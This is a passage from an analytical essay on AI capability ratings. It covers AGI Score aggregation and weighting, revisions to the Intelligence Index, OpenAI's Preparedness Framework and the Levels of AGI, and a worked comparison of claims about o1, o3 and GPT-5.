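Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of the criticism of their total score. They warn that a simple sum can hide critical failures. A system with full marks in everything except memory storage, where it scored zero, would have an AGI Score of 90%, but they write that it would have a form of amnesia and be severely limited. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total.

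Their definition of AGI doesn't allow compensation either, because a score of 100% requires full marks in all ten domains. This is why beating people on "many" tasks was not enough for the psychological definition in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. Compensation affects only scores below 100%. Chojecki's description of the AGI Score as "non-compensatory in spirit" therefore fits a score of 100%, while Fourati's criticism that it allows compensation applies to lower scores.

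Fourati's main argument for a stricter rule comes from research on people. Human abilities tend to be correlated, and a weak working memory can limit reasoning and learning. Similarly, one poor component can limit a whole complex machine. Fourati concludes that an AI that fails completely at memory or perception cannot be general, whatever its average score.

GPT-5's profile is a problem for this argument. It has full marks in mathematics despite scoring 4 out of 10 for working memory and zero for memory storage, so those weaknesses did not hold back its mathematics as they might a person's. They limit its performance on tasks that need those abilities. A system that can't store memories may be excellent at checking a contract but very poor at learning a job over six months.

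The argument also leads to false conclusions if it covers every domain equally. A deaf person could score close to zero for auditory processing but is still generally intelligent. Fourati applies the geometric mean inside each domain too, and GPT-5's auditory score falls from 60% to about 1% because it failed the tests of rhythm, music and speech sounds. That score is misleading for a system that got full marks for transcribing speech. Fourati uses these recalculations to argue that GPT-5's general competence is at most 24%, but they are better evidence that the rule can be too harsh.

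Outside the scoring, developers also compensate for a model's weaknesses. They give it a very long context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so that it can reread old material instead of remembering it. They add a search tool so it can look up facts it might otherwise invent. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience, and that search can't replace a memory of private events.

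*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) proposes a way to tell whether an aid improves an ability a system already has or hides the lack of one. Testers would run the system with all its aids, then with weakened ones, then with none. In a hypothetical example, two systems both start at 80% on a retrieval test. One falls to 70% and then 65%, so the aid was improving an ability the system already had. The other falls to 45% and then 20%, so most of its original score depended on the aid. Reynolds would also retest in new sessions after a day, three days and a week to see whether the system retained anything it had learned. These tests measure what a system can do alone, which matters less to a customer who always has the aids.

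The right rule depends on the purpose. A minimum in each domain is the only rule that fits a claim that a system has every ability of an educated adult. A minimum is nearly useless for tracking progress, because it would have recorded no change between GPT-4 and GPT-5. An average is better for that purpose, provided the ten scores are reported with it. When someone is deciding whether to use a system for a particular job, its scores in the domains the job needs are more informative than any total.

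### Why should ten domains weigh the same?

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth and because they don't know which abilities matter most in an AI. They don't give on-the-spot reasoning a higher weight, even though it strongly predicts how people do on other mental tests, because the same correlation may not hold for AI systems. They accept that other weights could be reasonable.

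Reynolds replies that equal weighting is a strong claim that all abilities matter equally, not a neutral choice. A slow system can still learn and reason over time, but one that retains nothing can't build on experience. Reynolds therefore proposes weighting each ability mainly by how closely it tracks general intelligence in people, adjusted for which abilities depend on which others. In an illustrative version, reasoning gets 14%, knowledge and mathematics 13% each, and speed only 6%.

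These weights give GPT-4 about 30% and GPT-5 about 64% on the published domain scores. Both scores go up, which is surprising for a critique that begins with current models' failure to remember. They rise because memory storage gets a weight of only 7%, down from 10%. Reynolds calls the percentages provisional, and they rest on human data that may not apply to machines. But they do show that the argument for using human correlations can conflict with the argument for giving memory more weight.

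An equally weighted score also depends on how its designers divide the mind into domains. Reynolds notes that the underlying psychological theory has a single broad ability for long-term storage and retrieval. Hendrycks and colleagues count storage and retrieval as two domains, so long-term memory makes up a fifth of the AGI Score. If the two were combined into one domain, scored at their average, GPT-4's AGI Score would be 28% and GPT-5's would be 61%.

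This change barely affects the plain average, but it has a large effect on the stricter rules. GPT-5's lowest domain score would rise from 0 to 2, because its 4 for retrieval would partly offset its 0 for storage. Its geometric mean would rise from about 15% to 54%. The rules meant to prevent one ability from hiding the absence of another are therefore the most sensitive to how abilities are divided into domains.

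Reynolds recommends publishing the equally weighted score with a range of scores under other weights. A difference of less than five points would mean that equal weighting did no harm, and a difference of more than ten would indicate a jagged profile. GPT-5's difference is only seven points, although it has full marks in two domains and zero in a third. Changing the weights can miss a gap like that, which is easy to see in the ten domain scores.

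## Checking whether the test or the scheme has changed

A model's rating can change while the model stays exactly the same. This is a re-rating, a change in level or score that comes from a changed test or scheme. On a chart that joins old and new numbers with a line, a re-rating looks just like progress or decline. Four different events can produce a new number:

| Event | How to recognize it |
|---|---|
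| The system improved | An older and a newer model have different scores on the same version of the test, in the same setup |
| Testers replaced the test | The version number or the list of tasks differs between the two scores |
| The scheme's owners rewrote it | Levels have appeared, disappeared or changed their names or definitions |
| Somebody rated an old system late | The date of the rating is long after the system's release |

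Several of these changes can happen at once. A company may release a better model in the same month that testers make their test harder, and the two can cancel out.

### Replaced tests: the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of several benchmarks into a score out of 100 called the Intelligence Index. It publishes a dated history of the index, which began in January 2024. One version lasted one day in August 2025, and four new versions started in September 2026. A score without a version number is therefore hard to interpret.

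The best-known revision of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is version 4.0, from January 2026. The top score fell from 73 to 50, and VentureBeat reports that Artificial Analysis intended this drop, to leave room for future models to improve. The company removed the MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (competition programming) tests. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.1% on MMLU-Pro and 96.7% on AIME 2025, where OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored only 0.2 points higher. This is called saturation, when leading systems score so high on a test that it no longer separates them. The high scores may also overstate the models' abilities, since some of the questions could have been in their training data.

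The replacements were much harder. GDPval-AA tests professional work such as making spreadsheets and slides, AA-Omniscience penalizes a model for answering wrongly instead of declining, and CritPt has 71 unpublished physics problems, of which Gemini 3 Pro solved 9.1%. Replacing a test that had a score of 97% with one like CritPt lowers any model's average.

Gemini 3 Pro offers the clearest comparison between the versions. It scored 73 on the old index, according to *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, and 48 on version 4.0, a drop of 25 points. GPT-5.2 also scored 73 on the old index, but at its "high" reasoning setting, whereas its score of 50 or 51 on version 4.0 (reports differ) was at "extra high".

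Later revisions lowered the scores of newer models too.

| Version of the index | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, from September 2025 | 73 | – | – |
| 4.0, from January 2026 | 48 | 64.9 | – |
| 4.1, from June 2026 | – | 60 | – |
| 4.1.1, from August 2026 | – | – | 63 |
| 4.3, from September 2026 | – | 50 | 51 |

On June 9, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9. A week later, Artificial Analysis released version 4.1 and the same model had 60. By September, in Artificial Analysis's results for version 4.3, it had 50. (All three scores include a safety fallback that passes some requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, so strictly they belong to a pair of models.)

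Fable 5 scored about 14 points higher than January's best model on version 4.0, which both models took. A reader who saw only the best model's score of about 50 in January and Fable 5's score of 50 in September could conclude that Fable 5 was no better.

Scores from one version can't be converted to another by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points. Fable 5 lost 10 points between versions 4.1 and 4.3, while Claude Opus 5 lost 12 between 4.1.1 and 4.3. Each model's loss depends on how well it does on the tests that are added or removed. The gaps between models change for the same reason. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 4 points ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on version 4.2 and 6 points ahead on version 4.3, which followed within days. Astra scores higher than Sol on both versions, so the improvement is real, but its size depends partly on the test. First place can also change, as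 it did when Claude Fable 5.1 led version 4.2 alone but shared the lead with Astra on version 4.3.

Some revisions keep the same list of tests but change how answers are marked. In August, Artificial Analysis switched to better grading models and a newer version of one test, and scores rose slightly. In September, it raised the time limit for running the answers to a scientific coding test from 60 seconds to 300, because correct but slow programs had failed under the old limit. A benchmark can also keep its name while most of its content changes. Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, went from 89 tasks to 66 between versions 2.1 and 4.0, and Artificial Analysis ran the new version with different agent software.

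The meaning of a familiar score can also change, which is harder to spot. GDPval-AA uses Elo ratings, a system from chess that ranks players by their wins and losses against each other. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis set the performance of human experts at 1000 on this scale. In September, it instead anchored the scale to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, set at 1600. After that, readers had to check whether 1000 still meant human-expert performance.

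### METR's re-estimates

METR measures AI models by their time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. In January 2026, METR enlarged its test set from 170 tasks to 228, roughly doubled the number that take a person eight hours or more, and moved to different test software. When it re-estimated older models, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from about 4 hours 49 minutes to about 5 hours 20 minutes, although Anthropic had not changed the model.

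That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the first estimate, which ranged from under 2 hours to over 20. METR had few very long tasks at the time, so a handful of successes or failures could change the result a lot. Adding long tasks was sensible, and METR needed them whether the estimates then rose or fell.

The effect on the trend was larger. Time horizons had doubled about every 165 days since 2023 in METR's earlier estimates, compared with about every 131 days in the new ones. A forecaster who combined old estimates for early models with new estimates for recent ones on one chart would get a third trend that holds for neither set of tasks.

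### Rewritten schemes: OpenAI's risk levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a policy for managing severe risks from its models. Under the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories. One of these, model autonomy, covered abilities a model would need to copy itself, improve itself or acquire resources. OpenAI published the ratings in system cards, the safety documents that accompany its releases.

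| Model | System card | Rating related to autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | Low for model autonomy |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | Medium for model autonomy |
| o3 | April 2025 | Below High for AI self-improvement |

These three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI said o3-mini was its first model to reach Medium for autonomy and attributed this to improved coding and research engineering. A reader would then have expected o3 to stay at Medium or rise to High.

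OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025, the day before it released o3. The new version has only two levels, High and Critical. It also splits up the old autonomy category. AI self-improvement still has formal thresholds, but long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became research categories, which OpenAI studies without assigning a level. The o3 system card therefore says only that the model did not reach High in any of the three tracked categories: biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

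The sequence "Low, Medium, no level" doesn't show that risk fell. "Below High" also isn't equivalent to "Low or Medium", because the new category is narrower and its High level has a new definition. A model now reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. No public record shows what rating o3 would have received under the old rules.

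OpenAI explained that Low and Medium played no practical part in its safety work, which is mostly right. Under the old rules, it could release any model rated Medium or below once safeguards were in place, so a move from Low to Medium never stopped a release. But for people outside OpenAI, that move between o1 and o3-mini was a useful early warning, and they no longer get warnings of that kind.

### Rewritten schemes: Levels of AGI

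The September 2025 revision of "Levels of AGI" is a much milder case, though its date may suggest a bigger change. Morris and colleagues renamed level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" because they thought the new word described it better, but they didn't change the requirement. A reader can therefore replace "Virtuoso" with "Exceptional" in any older placement.

The placements, however, are old. The revised paper still describes frontier language models "as of this writing in September 2023", and still lists Competent AGI as "not yet achieved". It does not rate GPT-5, but someone who looked only at the paper's date could conclude that Google DeepMind had rated GPT-5 below Competent, because OpenAI released the model in August 2025, a month before the revision.

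Another passage confirms that the team did not update the older text. It puts the most advanced generative models at ASL-2, the second of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels for dangerous capabilities. That was true in 2023, but Anthropic had applied the stricter ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

The same caution applies to any document that its writers revise in parts. The date on the cover shows when they last changed anything, not when they made a particular placement. The date of the placement may appear only in the body of the text, as it does here.

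### Late ratings: GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the AGI Score

GPT-4's AGI Score of 27% came 31 months after the model's release. The scale did not exist in 2023, so the score can't show what experts thought of GPT-4 then, and it isn't a downgrade from the "early AGI" label in the "Sparks" paper.

Late ratings have a real advantage, though. GPT-4 and GPT-5 have scores from the same battery, published together, so the rise from 27% to 57% can't come from a change of test. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, argue that debates about AGI need a precise definition for exactly this kind of like-for-like comparison. (Adam Khoja also co-wrote the paper that introduced the score.)

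The weakness of a late rating is that its designers already know which abilities later models gained. A scheme that includes those abilities will make the old model look worse than people would have judged it at the time. Khoja and Hiscott name image and audio support among GPT-5's main improvements. Vision and hearing account for 10 of the 30 points that separate GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the image-related parts of working memory account for another 2. Someone who designed a test for text-only chatbots in March 2023 might well have left all of these out. They still belong in the comparison, because sight and hearing are part of human cognition. But GPT-4's 27% score reflects a broader idea of the task than most people applied to the model when it was new.

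GPT-5's score changed within weeks. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* gave it as 58%, as did Fourati, but Khoja and Hiscott gave 57% on October 22, 2025. The 58% was probably not a forecast, even though the newsletter called GPT-5 "anticipated", because the model had been available since August.

The most likely explanation is a correction to the total. Fourati copied both the total, 58, and the scores for the narrower abilities, which add up to 57. A new test would probably have changed some of the narrower scores. One point hardly matters for judging GPT-5, and finding 58% in one article and 57% in another probably doesn't mean that the model got worse or that two teams disagreed about it.

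### Do the goalposts keep moving?

People who think AI gets too little credit see a pattern in revisions like these. They say that whenever a machine passes a test of intelligence, somebody declares that it was never a good test. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes this complaint and cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. He has argued that when machines acquire an ability once thought uniquely human, people redraw the boundary of "real intelligence" and dismiss the ability as mechanical. Chess was treated as a sign of thinking until Deep Blue's victory in 1997, after which it mattered less. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025 by convincing judges in text conversations that it was human, and the result got little attention.

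The article also reports a friend's suggestion that most people from 1995, if they could try today's AI, would call its intelligence humanlike or even superhuman. They may well do so, but a first impression is a poor standard. It would take them time to discover that the same system invents court cases or forgets its users overnight, and some would then change their minds for good reasons.

The usual reply is that testers have to make tests harder, because if every leading model gets 97%, buyers can't use the test to tell which is better and researchers can't use it to tell whether the next one has improved. This reply is convincing for the Intelligence Index, because Artificial Analysis never set a score that would mean AGI. Cutting the top score from 73 to 50 therefore took away no achievement, and the models can still do everything they could do in December. ARC Prize's successive versions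 of its puzzles raise the same issue, since the foundation doesn't treat a high score as proof of AGI either.

Saturation is a weaker reason for changing a test that has a fixed pass mark, such as human-level performance. The test may no longer rank the leading models because they have all reached human level on it. A harder test could rank them again, but failing it wouldn't show that they had missed the original mark.

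Sometimes, though, a machine's success shows that the test was a poor measure of what people cared about. Chess seemed to require general intelligence because the people who played it well had many other abilities. Deep Blue had none of those abilities, so its victory was good evidence that a machine could master chess without being able to do anything else. Dropping chess as a sign of general intelligence was a reasonable response to this new information.

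Morris and colleagues make a bad argument and a good one against the Turing test. The bad one is that modern language models pass some versions of the test, so it is clearly insufficient for identifying AGI. By itself, this is the reasoning Hofstadter complains about, in which a test must be wrong because a machine passed it. The good one is that the test often shows how easy people are to fool. Their evidence includes Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 work, in which a very simple chatbot, ELIZA, led some users to believe that it understood them. Anyone could have made this objection decades before a language model passed the test, and it would be just as strong if every model still failed.

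The proposed living benchmark could itself be accused of moving the goalposts one day, because a determined sceptic could keep adding tasks until a system failed one. Dated task lists would help here too, because a system that passed the 2027 list would keep that result, and the sceptic would have to argue openly that the tasks added in 2028 matter more.

### A rule for judging revisions

A revision to a test or scheme is justified if the reason for it would be just as good whoever the results favoured, and if the people who made it show how some older systems score on the new version. The first condition rules out reasons invented to suit a result. The second lets readers separate the effect of the revision from changes in the systems.

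Version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index does well on both. The public scores on the removed tests were close to the ceiling for rival companies' models alike, and Gemini 3 Pro has scores from before and after the change. In June, Artificial Analysis removed a saturated instruction-following test but helpfully promised to keep running it on new models. Its reasons for the version 4.2 decisions are good whichever company is ahead. It said that it had held back updates during recent major launches to keep the index stable, and it raised the share of the score that comes from private test material from 20% to 40% to make it harder for developers to prepare for the questions.

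Saturation and cheating don't explain everything Artificial Analysis changed. A saturated mathematics test is a reason to use harder mathematics, but the company moved the index towards paid professional work. The category for agent tasks made up 25% of the score in January and 34% in June, and by October its successor, Knowledge Work, was back at 25%. Neither saturation nor cheating determines the right percentage. The weights reflect a view about which abilities matter, and someone who disagrees can reasonably prefer the older index or the scores for separate tests.

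OpenAI's revision meets the first condition but not the second. If the lower levels never affected a decision, that was a reason to drop them regardless of how o3 performed. OpenAI could have released a Medium model without the change, though the timing looks suspicious. But it didn't provide a link between the two versions. If it had also rated o3 under the old levels, outsiders would have known whether autonomy had risen again since o3-mini.

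When a revision doesn't link its ratings to the old ones, it is safest to treat the two sets as being on separate scales. A "Medium" rating from January 2025 and a "below High" rating from April 2025 can both be accurate, but a reader can't measure change by comparing them.

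## Worked case: o1, o3 and GPT-5

OpenAI released o1, o3 and GPT-5 between September 2024 and August 2025. o1 and o3 are reasoning models, and GPT-5 pairs a reasoning model with a faster one. People have called one or another of them a human-level problem solver, AGI, not AGI, "expert-level" and 57% of the way to AGI. These claims are easier to check than claims about GPT-4, because most have an exact date and outsiders tested several versions of the systems on the same puzzles.

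### o1 and stage two

In July 2024, OpenAI's leaders said the company was at stage one of its five stages, but close to stage two. On September 18, about a week after OpenAI released a preview of o1, chief executive Sam Altman said the model's reasoning was taking the company to the beginning of stage two, according to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024). On October 1, he told OpenAI's developer conference that the company had "clearly got to level two" with o1, according to the transcript in Latent Space's *DevDay 2024* (2024). The public had only the preview on both dates, so the stronger wording didn't follow a new release.

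Altman gave little evidence. Axios' *Sam Altman: AI's next great leaps forward* (2024) reports that in late September he said o1 was better at mathematics than all but the top few hundred students in the United States and worked at the level of upper-echelon programmers. At the conference, he said it could do "really quite impressive" tasks, but two transcripts disagree about which tasks he meant. Latent Space has "Python tasks", which would mean programming, while a video from the same week has the much broader "cognitive tasks". "Cognitive" is more likely, since Latent Space worked from poor audio and its transcript also has "prefix cube" where Altman presumably said "Rubik's cube".

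These remarks leave most of the stage-two standard undefined. Altman compared o1 with students and programmers in two subjects, while stage two refers to human-level problem-solving in general. Strong results in mathematics make the claim plausible, but without stated tasks or a pass mark, no test result could have shown that he was wrong.

The video *OpenAI: 'We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning'* is a sympathetic assessment by the creator of SimpleBench, a reasoning test on which people outscored the models of the time. It describes a mathematics professor who got a new and correct proof in 43 seconds from o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, and found it more elegant than the human proof. But o1-preview solved only 7.7% of SciCode, a set of 80 research problems, some of which build on Nobel Prize-winning work. SimpleBench's creator argues that these problems suit stage four better than stage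 two, because the average person couldn't solve them either. This defence is fair if stage two means an average person's ability, but weaker if it means a scientist's.

The video's main argument is that it had become easier to invent a reasoning problem that o1 passes and an educated adult fails than the reverse. This is a reasonable meaning for "human-level", but o1 can meet it and still fail many problems that people find easy.

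Hardly anyone claimed that o1 was AGI. Altman placed it at stage two but said in the same answer that it didn't feel like AGI "in a few important ways", and that most people probably wouldn't call even a stage-three agent AGI. He considered the ability to speed up scientific discovery a very important part of AGI. In September he had compared o1 to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and at o1's launch he had called the new model "still flawed, still limited".

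Outside tests support a middle view. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that o1-pro, which uses more computing than o1, scored 23.3% on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the grid puzzles. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model before o1, had scored 5%. The gain is large, but the two people who first tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

### Why o3 scored 87.5%, 53% and 3%

ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 in December 2024 and the released model in April 2025. All the scores below come from "semi-private" puzzles, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to outside companies' systems to test their models.

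| Reported | Version of o3 | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Preview, 6 samples per puzzle | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% |
| December 2024 | Preview, 1,024 samples per puzzle | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% |
| April 2025 | Released model, low effort | ARC-AGI-1 | 41% |
| April 2025 | Released model, medium effort | ARC-AGI-1 | 53% |
| May 2025 | Released model, medium effort | ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% |

The two preview scores come from the same model on the same 100 puzzles. With about 172 times as much computing, the score rose by about 12 points and the average time per puzzle rose from 1.3 minutes to 13.8.

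Published costs for the 87.5% run vary widely. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) gives a total of about $346,000, or $3,460 per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues give $20,000 per puzzle, and ARC Prize now gives $4,560. OpenAI hadn't set a price for o3 in December, so ARC Prize later used the price of o1-pro and then that of o3-pro. A dollar figure for the run therefore means little without the date of the estimate. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

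o3's score on the same test fell from 87.5% for the December preview to 53% for the model released in April. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists five differences between the two versions that OpenAI confirmed or described. The released o3 was a different model, it could handle images, it had less computing power available for each answer, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, but didn't train the released model on them directly. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each difference contributed to the drop.

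The released model also had a "high" effort setting, but it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got about 30 right. That is a score of 82% if the missing answers don't count and about 30% if they count as wrong. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because the answers that came back quickly were more often correct and the 37 puzzles were probably easier than the rest. Quoting the 82% alone could have made the released o3 look almost as good as the preview.

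o3's drop from 53% to 3% comes entirely from the harder test, since the model and the effort setting stayed the same. ARC-AGI-2 has larger grids and often combines several rules. In one puzzle, the solver has to crop the grid to a frame, resize the coloured shapes and fit each one into a hole of the same shape. A score of 3% means o3 solved three or four of the 120 puzzles.

Chollet and colleagues generally don't treat scores below 5% as meaningful, because a model can get a few puzzles right by luck or by using a shallow pattern. o3-mini, a smaller model, also scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, although it had scored only 34.5% on ARC-AGI-1. This is the opposite of saturation, because the test was too hard to separate a stronger model from a weaker one. The 3% is good evidence that o3 couldn't solve these puzzles, but it is no evidence that o3 was as weak as o3-mini.

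People did far better than o3. Chollet and colleagues tested candidate puzzles on 407 people from varied professions, who typically took a little over two minutes on each. On the puzzles in the final version, people succeeded in 75% of attempts on average. That average is somewhat inflated because the designers kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved it. They also set out to make puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. The gap between o3 and people was real, but its size partly reflects these choices.

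### Cowen and Chollet on whether o3 was AGI

On April 16, 2025, the day OpenAI released o3, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote "I think it is AGI, seriously" in the Marginal Revolution post *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025). Cowen dismissed benchmarks, and his criterion for AGI was "I know it when I see it". He suggested that readers ask o3 lots of questions, then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be.

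In a follow-up post, *A note on o3 and AGI* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), Cowen says he had asked o3, for example, why early works by the painter David Burliuk cost more than late ones, and how Donald Trump's trade policy would affect Knoxville, Tennessee. He thought even human experts would struggle to match its answers. He also conceded that people could trick the model with simple questions, and said he didn't mind if others refused to call it AGI.

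François Chollet had reached the opposite verdict in December. He called the preview's result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but didn't think o3 was AGI yet because it still failed some very easy tasks. Even with the larger computing budget, the preview missed about 9% of the public puzzles. By his criterion, AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. He expected o3 to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of computing. The released model scored 3%, which fits that prediction, though Chollet was writing about the preview.

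Cowen and Chollet were therefore rating different versions of o3, but this probably didn't cause their disagreement, since the released version did worse on Chollet's puzzles and ARC Prize still described AGI as unsolved in April. They more likely disagreed because Cowen judged o3 by its best work across a wide range of difficult questions, while Chollet looked for any kind of easy task it couldn't do. A system with uneven abilities can pass Cowen's test and fail Chollet's, and both men acknowledged that o3 had striking strengths but failed some simple tasks.

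Chollet's criterion is more useful to other people than Cowen's, because anyone can produce a task and test it on people and on a model. Cowen's depends on what the user expected beforehand, so two people who saw the same answers could reach opposite verdicts. But Chollet's is also very strict, because a system that outperformed people at everything else would not count as AGI if it did worse than people on a single family of odd puzzles.

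A day after Cowen's first post, Gary Marcus raised a related objection in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*: Cowen engaged with none of the existing definitions and never explained why o3 met his standard when earlier models had not. The second point is especially damaging to the idea of an "AGI day", which requires something to have changed on that day. Marcus also cites a test by Colin Fraser, a frequent critic of language models, in which o3 got only about 87% of a set of additions right. Cowen's concession about simple questions partly answers this, but it fits poorly with his claim that o3 beat people "pretty much across the board".

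The Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* calls the score "conclusive disconfirmation" of Cowen's claim. The score would be conclusive only if AGI had to be good at such puzzles, and Cowen had already rejected benchmarks as the standard. It does count against his broader statement about beating people across the board.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, said he didn't know whether o3 was AGI, given the problems of definition, but that people could credibly call it "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). His term describes o3 better than a plain yes or no does. He used it to mean a system that is superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that they often need expertise to know where to trust it.

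### Did o3 adapt or search?

Pfister and Jud, whose research institute Lab42 had hosted earlier competitions on the puzzles, also concluded that o3 was not AGI. Unlike Marcus, they based their argument on how they thought the preview had scored 87.5%.

Pfister and Jud define intelligence as the ability to achieve diverse goals efficiently in diverse and unfamiliar conditions, with as little prior knowledge as possible. In their view, ARC-AGI-1 tests only a small part of this. In every puzzle, the solver combines a few basic operations, such as mirroring or recolouring, into a rule, and can check that rule against the example grids before answering. A system with enough computing power can therefore try huge numbers of combinations until one fits, and Pfister and Jud say o3 did this.

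Most problems outside the test require deciding what matters before comparing solutions. A person planning a trip, for example, has to choose criteria such as price and time before comparing routes. Often there is also no way to try a solution in advance. Pfister and Jud conclude that mass trial and error can't be a basis for AGI.

Their criticism of the test is well founded. Chollet and colleagues report that in a 2020 competition, the best entry solved 20% of the private puzzles, but the entries together solved 49%, mostly by brute-force search. Nearly half the puzzles may therefore have been solvable without intelligence.

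Their account of o3 is less certain, because OpenAI hadn't published how the model worked and Chollet admitted he was speculating. He also thought o3 searched, but through possible chains of reasoning in ordinary language, which it put together anew for each puzzle. He said the result came from more than brute force, because GPT-4 couldn't have matched it with any amount of extra computing.

The preview's scores slightly support Chollet's view. The preview reached 75.7% with only six samples per puzzle, so most of its success didn't depend on drawing a thousand samples. But each sample averaged about 56,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left plenty of room for trial and error within a single attempt. The later 3% on ARC-AGI-2 doesn't settle the question either, because Chollet and colleagues designed that test to resist brute force but also made it harder in other ways.

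### GPT-5 at launch

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and its announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), promised "expert-level intelligence" for everyone. According to OpenAI, GPT-5 matched or beat experts in roughly half of cases on tasks from more than 40 occupations, including law, logistics, sales and engineering. The result comes from an internal benchmark, so outsiders couldn't repeat it. The announcement doesn't mention the five stages, although Altman had used them to describe o1 less than a year earlier.

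Altman told reporters that GPT-5 was "clearly a model that is generally intelligent", according to CP24's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT-5 as AI race accelerates* (2025). But he also said that it couldn't keep learning from new things it encounters in use, an ability he thought AGI should have. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, not AGI but capable of generating software on demand* (2025), he calls this one of many important things still missing. An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that GPT-5 met "some early criteria for AGI" but had key limitations in persistent memory, autonomy and adaptability. The spokesperson didn't identify the criteria, so nobody can check that part of the claim.

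| Description of GPT-5 | What the rater assessed | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| "Expert-level" (OpenAI) | GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, for the comparison with experts | Experts in more than 40 occupations |
| Not AGI (Altman) | GPT-5 in general | Continuous learning, among other things |
| AGI Score of 57% (Hendrycks and colleagues) | GPT-5 in "Auto" mode | A well-educated adult |
| High biological and chemical risk (OpenAI) | "GPT-5 thinking" | Meaningful help to a novice in causing severe biological harm |

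In ChatGPT, the name "GPT-5" covered a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each request. Hendrycks and colleagues used Auto mode, where the router decides, while OpenAI's reported comparison with experts used high reasoning effort. The AGI Score may therefore understate what the reasoning model could do, although more thinking time wouldn't have given GPT-5 a lasting memory.

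GPT-5 scored zero on the AGI Score for long-term memory storage, the domain closest to the learning that Altman said was missing. A system without this ability isn't AGI by either Altman's standard or the AGI Score's.

OpenAI treated GPT-5 thinking as High for biological and chemical risk and applied the matching safeguards as a precaution. It said that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. The risk rating therefore shows which protections OpenAI switched on, and isn't proof that the model had passed the threshold. Four months earlier, o3 had stayed below High under the same rules, so part of the apparent rise may come from greater caution. OpenAI's Medium rating for o1 isn't comparable, because it came from the older version of those rules.

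No one responsible for Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI appears to have rated GPT-5, even in the September 2025 revision of the paper. Morris's comments on "emerging AGI" in Scientific American predate GPT-5. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* stated in 2026 that no public system had reached Competent AGI, but this is an outsider's summary of the scheme, not a new assessment.

An outside rater could start with OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 with experts. If those experts were typical skilled adults, matching or beating them about half the time would put GPT-5 near the median, and so at about Competent on those tasks. But its general level would depend on how the rater treated its weakness at learning new skills. The rater would choose Emerging if they considered learning required, but could argue for Competent if they counted the weakness as a single gap among many strengths.

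### Sorting the disagreements

The statements about these three systems contain eight apparent conflicts. Some are disputes between people, and others are pairs of results that seem incompatible.

| Apparent conflict | Main cause |
|---|---|
| o1 reached stage two but wasn't AGI | Criterion |
| o1 was a human-level problem solver but solved 7.7% of SciCode | Criterion |
| o3's preview adapted to new puzzles, or searched through ready-made operations | What the model did |
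| o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, then 53% | Object |
| o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 but 3% on ARC-AGI-2 | Criterion |
| o3 was AGI, or it wasn't | Criterion |
| GPT-5 was expert-level but only 57% of the way to AGI | Criterion |
| GPT-5 was generally intelligent but not AGI | Criterion |

Six of the eight disagreements come mainly from different criteria, counting the choice of test as part of the criterion. One comes from a difference in the object being rated, and one is about what the model did. Two of the six also involve different objects, since Cowen and Chollet judged different versions of o3 and the two GPT-5 results come from different settings. Another reader might divide the list differently, but disputes about the facts would not be the largest group under any reasonable count.

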